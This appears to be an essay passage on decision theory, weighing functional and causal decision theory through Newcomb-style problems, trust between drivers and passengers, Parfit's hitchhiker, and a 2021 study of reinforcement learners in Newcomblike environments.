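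The reader of Schwarz's post who called predictors like the one in Newcomb's Revenge rare argued along these lines in April 2023, citing Soares's 2014 claim that problems like Newcomb's are everywhere. People constantly judge others' characters to decide how much power to give them or how vulnerable to make themselves to them. A trustworthy person gets the large benefit of being trusted and gives up the smaller benefit of abusing that trust, much as a one-boxer gets the million and forgoes the $1,000.

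In an example with invented numbers, a hundred people are stranded. Half are payers, who would pay an ordinary driver once they were safe, and the rest are refusers, who would not. Each ride costs the driver $50, and the fare is $100. Drivers can tell payers from refusers with 90% accuracy.

| Whom the driver takes | Rides | Cost | Fares | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People he expects to pay | 50 | $2,500 | $4,500 | $2,000 |
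| People he expects would refuse to pay an ordinary driver | 50 | $2,500 | $0 | −$2,500 |

The ordinary driver takes 45 payers, and 5 refusers by mistake. The reversed driver, like the predictor in Newcomb's Revenge, favours people for what they would do in a different problem. He takes 45 refusers, and 5 payers by mistake. Nobody gains by paying him, because he isn't forecasting whether they will. He would lose $2,000 even if the 5 payers paid out of honesty.

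Suppose a ride is worth $1,000 to each passenger. With an ordinary driver, the expected gain is $810 for a payer and $100 for a refuser. With a reversed driver, it is $100 for a payer and $900 for a refuser. Refusers do better overall only if more than about 47% of drivers are reversed. That is close to the break-even share for Newcomb's Problem and Newcomb's Revenge, but here we have a reason to expect the real share to be much lower, because reversed drivers, unlike ordinary ones, need someone to cover their losses. It would therefore be strange to give the two kinds of driver equal weight in this world.

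The passengers also influence the drivers. At this accuracy, an ordinary driver makes a profit only if more than 10% of people are payers. Below that, the refusers he takes by mistake cost him more than he earns from the payers, so he stops offering rides, and payers gain nothing from being trustworthy. If more than 90% are payers, he earns more by taking everyone than by turning people away based on a fallible forecast, so refusers ride for free. Once passengers noticed this, those who pay only to be chosen would stop paying, and forecasting would become worthwhile again. So even with ordinary drivers, how well payers do depends on how many other people pay.

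### From drivers to predictors with boxes

The ecology favours ordinary drivers over reversed ones, but it doesn't yet favour Newcomb's predictor over its opposite in Newcomb's Revenge. Unlike a driver who collects a fare, Newcomb's predictor gives $1,000,000 to almost everyone who one-boxes and gets nothing back. If a predictor that loses money can't last, neither of the predictors with boxes would last long.

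A defender of FDT can answer that people rarely face Newcomb's Problem itself, and that it matters as a simplified model of trust. This is reasonable, but she is now claiming that trustworthy people do better in ordinary exchanges, rather than that one-boxers do better in Newcomb's Problem. A follower of FDT may pay drivers and take both boxes, or refuse to pay and take one box, because these are separate outputs of her decision function. To infer one claim from the other, the defender has to assume that people would behave the same way in both situations, or that predictors think they would.

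Some predictors also profit from people who reliably comply. A blackmailer who can predict how her victims will respond targets the ones who will pay, as ransomware criminals do. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the victim can pay $1,000 or lose $1,000,000 when the secret comes out. A follower of FDT therefore refuses as long as the blackmailer mistakenly targets refusers less than 0.1% of the time.

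Blackmailers like this one differ from reversed drivers because they forecast how the victim will respond to the blackmail itself, which a follower of FDT can take into account. For her to lose money as she does in Newcomb's Revenge, a predictor has to profit from avoiding people who behave well in a different situation. For example, a fraudulent company might hire only salespeople who it thinks would cheat an ordinary business partner, because it expects them to cheat its customers too. A follower of FDT who cared only about money might be willing to do the job, but she wouldn't get it, because she would have treated the partner honestly. Such a company can make money, but it depends on customers' trust, and customers would stop trusting companies if most of them were like this. Predictors of this kind are therefore probably less common than those that look for honest people, although this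 argument doesn't show how much less common.

### What the driver sees

The ecology argument supports FDT only if a follower of FDT would pay the driver. In the comments on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, one reader claimed that such a follower wouldn't pay a human driver. The driver looks at her face, which may correlate with what she will do, but he doesn't run her decision function or anything close to it. When she imagines the function returning "refuse", she holds her face fixed, just as she holds her genes fixed when a predictor reads a gene. So she would keep her money in the city, and if she expected to keep it, the driver would leave her behind.

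Another reader replied that a human driver may be bad at predicting FDT in the abstract but good at predicting a person who tries to follow it. The objector answered that the driver really detects the passenger's own belief about what she will do, so the driver's accuracy isn't the issue. This may rescue FDT, as the objector later acknowledged. If the passenger knows herself well, her belief that she will pay comes from her decision function returning "pay", and that belief shows in her face. The driver's forecast then depends on the function's output through her belief, so she should pay.

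But if the forecast tracks her beliefs, she could also get the ride by falsely believing that she will pay. One comment in the thread says that a follower of FDT would pay $50 for a temporary false belief that she was going to pay $100. If she could buy that belief, she would get the ride and keep the $100, so paying the fare is her best policy only if she can't deceive herself.

The same doubt applies to many everyday examples, including job interviews, which supporters of the argument from everyday life often mention. Suppose a candidate who seems confident will get a job worth $100,000 however she behaves in the interview. A candidate who seems shy won't get it, and if she acts boldly the interviewers will laugh at her, which is as bad as losing $10. Acting timidly is at least as good in both cases, so a follower of CDT acts timidly. But if people seem shy *because* they know they are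 going to be timid, a candidate who reasons this way will seem shy and won't get the job.

Some people are afraid of being laughed at, and this fear may instead make them both seem shy and act timidly. If so, acting boldly would not improve the candidate's first impression and would only cost her $10. The interviewers would observe the same correlation in either case. A follower of FDT should be bold in the first case and timid in this one, so she needs to know what causes first impressions before she can apply the theory.

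She can't learn this from a track record, as the gene-reader case showed. In one parable, a billionaire lets his guests take either an opaque box that may hold $1,000 or both the box and a visible $1 bill. Guests who took only the box have averaged $216, and guests who took both have averaged $113, but he fills the box only for people who believe in God. Guests who find this out should take the extra dollar whether or not they believe in God, and all three theories agree.

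### What people want besides money

In reply to his reader, Schwarz agreed that problems like Newcomb's might be common if people cared only about things like money, pleasure or years in prison. But he said real people also care about the other person, integrity and morality, their reputation, and punishing those who make unfair offers.

These concerns give a follower of CDT her own reasons to pay the driver. If breaking her promise would upset her more than losing $1,000, paying has better consequences, so she will pay. The driver can see this, and she survives. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* similarly says that people vote even when they don't expect to change the result, because voting makes them feel good and makes a good impression on others. Both are ordinary effects of voting. If most everyday trust works like this, trustworthy people can benefit from it without FDT.

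A defender of FDT may object that this explanation is too easy, since we can explain any act by supposing that the agent values it. We wouldn't explain a payment to Newcomb's predictor by saying that the agent must be fond of the predictor. The objection has some merit when someone invents a value to explain a single case, but people show in many other situations that they care about honesty and reputation.

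A conscience also has a limited price. Suppose breaking her promise would be as bad for the passenger as losing $5,000. If she follows CDT, she gets a ride when the fare is $1,000, but not when it is $10,000, because she would rather have a bad conscience than pay that much. A follower of FDT who has no conscience at all will pay any fare *F* for which

$$0.99\,F+10{,}000<990{,}000$$

or up to about $989,900. So the theories still come apart when a great deal depends on someone's word and her conscience isn't strong enough to make her keep it. Schwarz's reply makes such cases rarer but doesn't remove them.

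### A useful disposition and a rational act

Parfit thought that even if the ecology rewards trustworthy people, it remains open whether the passenger acts rationally when he pays. The hitchhiker appears in his discussion of the Self-interest Theory, under which it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you. By that standard, the passenger would be irrational to pay once he is home, but he should also make himself trustworthy if he can, because trustworthy people get driven home.

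Parfit denies that this makes the theory fail by its own standard. The passenger is stranded because of a disposition that, according to the theory, he should have gotten rid of if he could. If a doctor tells a patient to move to a healthier climate, and the patient refuses and dies, we don't blame the doctor's advice. Parfit also gives an example without a predictor, in which a disposition that is good for someone sometimes leads her to do what is worse for her. Kate is a writer who cares so much about her books that she often works until she collapses and becomes depressed. But if she cared less, her work would bore her and she would be less happy overall.

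Schwarz says it is standard lore in decision theory that irrational people are sometimes better off. Someone who accepts this can agree that ordinary drivers far outnumber reversed ones, advise everyone to become trustworthy, and still say it is irrational to pay once you are safe. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* distinguishes a standard for acts from a procedure for deciding, much as MacAskill did, and thinks "useful" may be a better word than "rational" for a good procedure. Another commenter finds it very confusing that people say they don't want to die in a desert and then prefer the algorithm that makes them die there.

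Yudkowsky and Soares don't accept this division of labour. They think CDT is a weak candidate for the correct theory of rational choice because it implies that its followers should stop using it for future problems of this kind. Some defenders of CDT, including James Joyce, accept that a rational agent will be inconsistent over time. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange to hide textbooks from her in case she learned the correct theory and suffered for it.

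The daughter example shows that we care about dispositions, which Parfit accepts, but the disposition we should want her to have depends on which drivers she will meet. If most of them were reversed, a loving parent would hope that she was someone who would refuse to pay ordinary drivers. So this argument for FDT relies on a guess about which kinds of drivers are common, and it doesn't show that paying is rational in every world where someone makes the offer.

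### Learning which predictors there are

An agent who can learn from experience doesn't have to guess. One researcher argued in an online discussion of learning agents that this resolves many of the puzzles. If an agent meets the same predictor repeatedly, and the predictor learns from what she does, one-boxing today causes it to fill the box tomorrow. A patient agent will discover this and one-box for ordinary causal reasons.

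The other participant pointed out that this depends on the agent facing more such problems later. In the last one she expects to face, she has no future payoffs to protect, so she takes both boxes, and a good predictor foresees that she will. She then has nothing to protect in the second-to-last problem either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier one. The researcher asked in reply how the agent could know that the predictor would be right the first time. She must have learned it somehow, the researcher argued, perhaps by meeting many predictors in a row, and in that case she will again have learned that one-boxing leads predictors to cooperate.

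This works for predictors who respond to the agent's past behaviour. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, a 2021 conference paper, studied what happens when the surroundings respond directly to the agent's current policy. In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error which acts bring the most reward. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends on the current state and on the program's act. Bell and colleagues define a Newcomblike decision process as

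$$\langle S,\ A,\ T,\ R,\ \gamma\rangle$$

Here *S* is a finite set of states, *A* is a finite set of acts, and γ, which is at least 0 and below 1, sets how much future rewards count. *T* determines the next state and *R* the reward, and both may involve chance. Unlike in a Markov decision process, *T* and *R* depend on the program's whole policy as well as on the state and the act.

Bell and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car. Suppose its makers test it by randomly choosing a careful or an aggressive driving style each day. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way. The careful days bring fewer accidents, which presumably outweighs the longer journeys, so the test favours careful driving. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they rarely take risks, drivers start to cut them off and deny them right of way. Journeys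 become much longer, and some of the extra safety disappears. Here, too, people profit from someone else's reliable good behaviour, and Bell and colleagues cite reports of human drivers bullying timid self-driving cars in this way.

They compare careful driving to two-boxing, because it is the better act for any given reputation, while a reputation for it is costly. Their version of Newcomb's Problem has smaller sums, with 5 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor knows the program's policy but not its next act. If *x* is the probability with which the program one-boxes, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability *x*. The average rewards are

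$$\text{One-boxing: } 10x \qquad\qquad \text{Two-boxing: } 5+10x$$

For any fixed *x*, two-boxing brings 5 more. But a program that follows the policy earns, on average,

$$x\,(10x)+(1-x)(5+10x)=5+5x$$

which is highest when it always one-boxes.

Bell and colleagues studied programs that estimate the value of each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. They proved that if such a program settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every act it uses is a best act given that policy. In Newcomb's Problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. A program with accurate estimates therefore can't settle on one-boxing, and if it settles at all, it earns 5 when it could have earned 10. A program that stops experimenting too early may get stuck on one-boxing and earn 10, because it never learns that two-boxing would bring 5 more.

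Ratifiable policies always exist if the surroundings respond smoothly to changes in the policy, but a program may never settle on one. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each act a third of the time. A common kind of learner tends to move away from that policy whenever it gets near, and they proved that it almost surely never settles. They also ran a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss lowers the score by ten times as much as a win raises it, against an opponent who plays each move as often as the program does. In five runs, one kind of learner kept switching from move to move, at longer and longer intervals. They believe the switching would continue forever but couldn't prove it.

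Other researchers have studied learners that assign values to whole policies instead of single acts. These learners usually end up with the policy that earns the most among those they consider, so in Newcomb's Problem they one-box.

We can extend the model to a world that also contains Newcomb's Revenge. The program now has two states, one for each problem, and a share *w* of its encounters are Newcomb's Problem. Let *x* again be the probability that it one-boxes there, and suppose it always takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, where the predictor fills the opaque box with probability 1 − *x*. Its average reward is

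$$w\,(5+5x)+(1-w)(15-10x)$$

With these sums, one-boxing in Newcomb's Problem is the better policy when *w* is above two thirds. A learner that values single acts doesn't respond to *w*, because taking both boxes always brings it 5 more than taking one. If it settles, it two-boxes in both problems. When 90% of its encounters are Newcomb's Problem, it averages 6 and a one-boxer averages 9.5. When half of them are, it averages 10 and the one-boxer averages 7.5. A learner that compares whole policies can get the better result in both worlds.

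To do this, the agent has to try both one-boxing and two-boxing in Newcomb's Problem and keep track of what happens in other problems. If it only ever one-boxed, it would always find the opaque box empty in Newcomb's Revenge, and it couldn't tell a predictor that rewards two-boxers from one that never rewards anybody. The predictors also have to stay much the same while the agent experiments. If their number changes with the number of people worth predicting, as the number of drivers does, what the agent has learned may soon be out of date.
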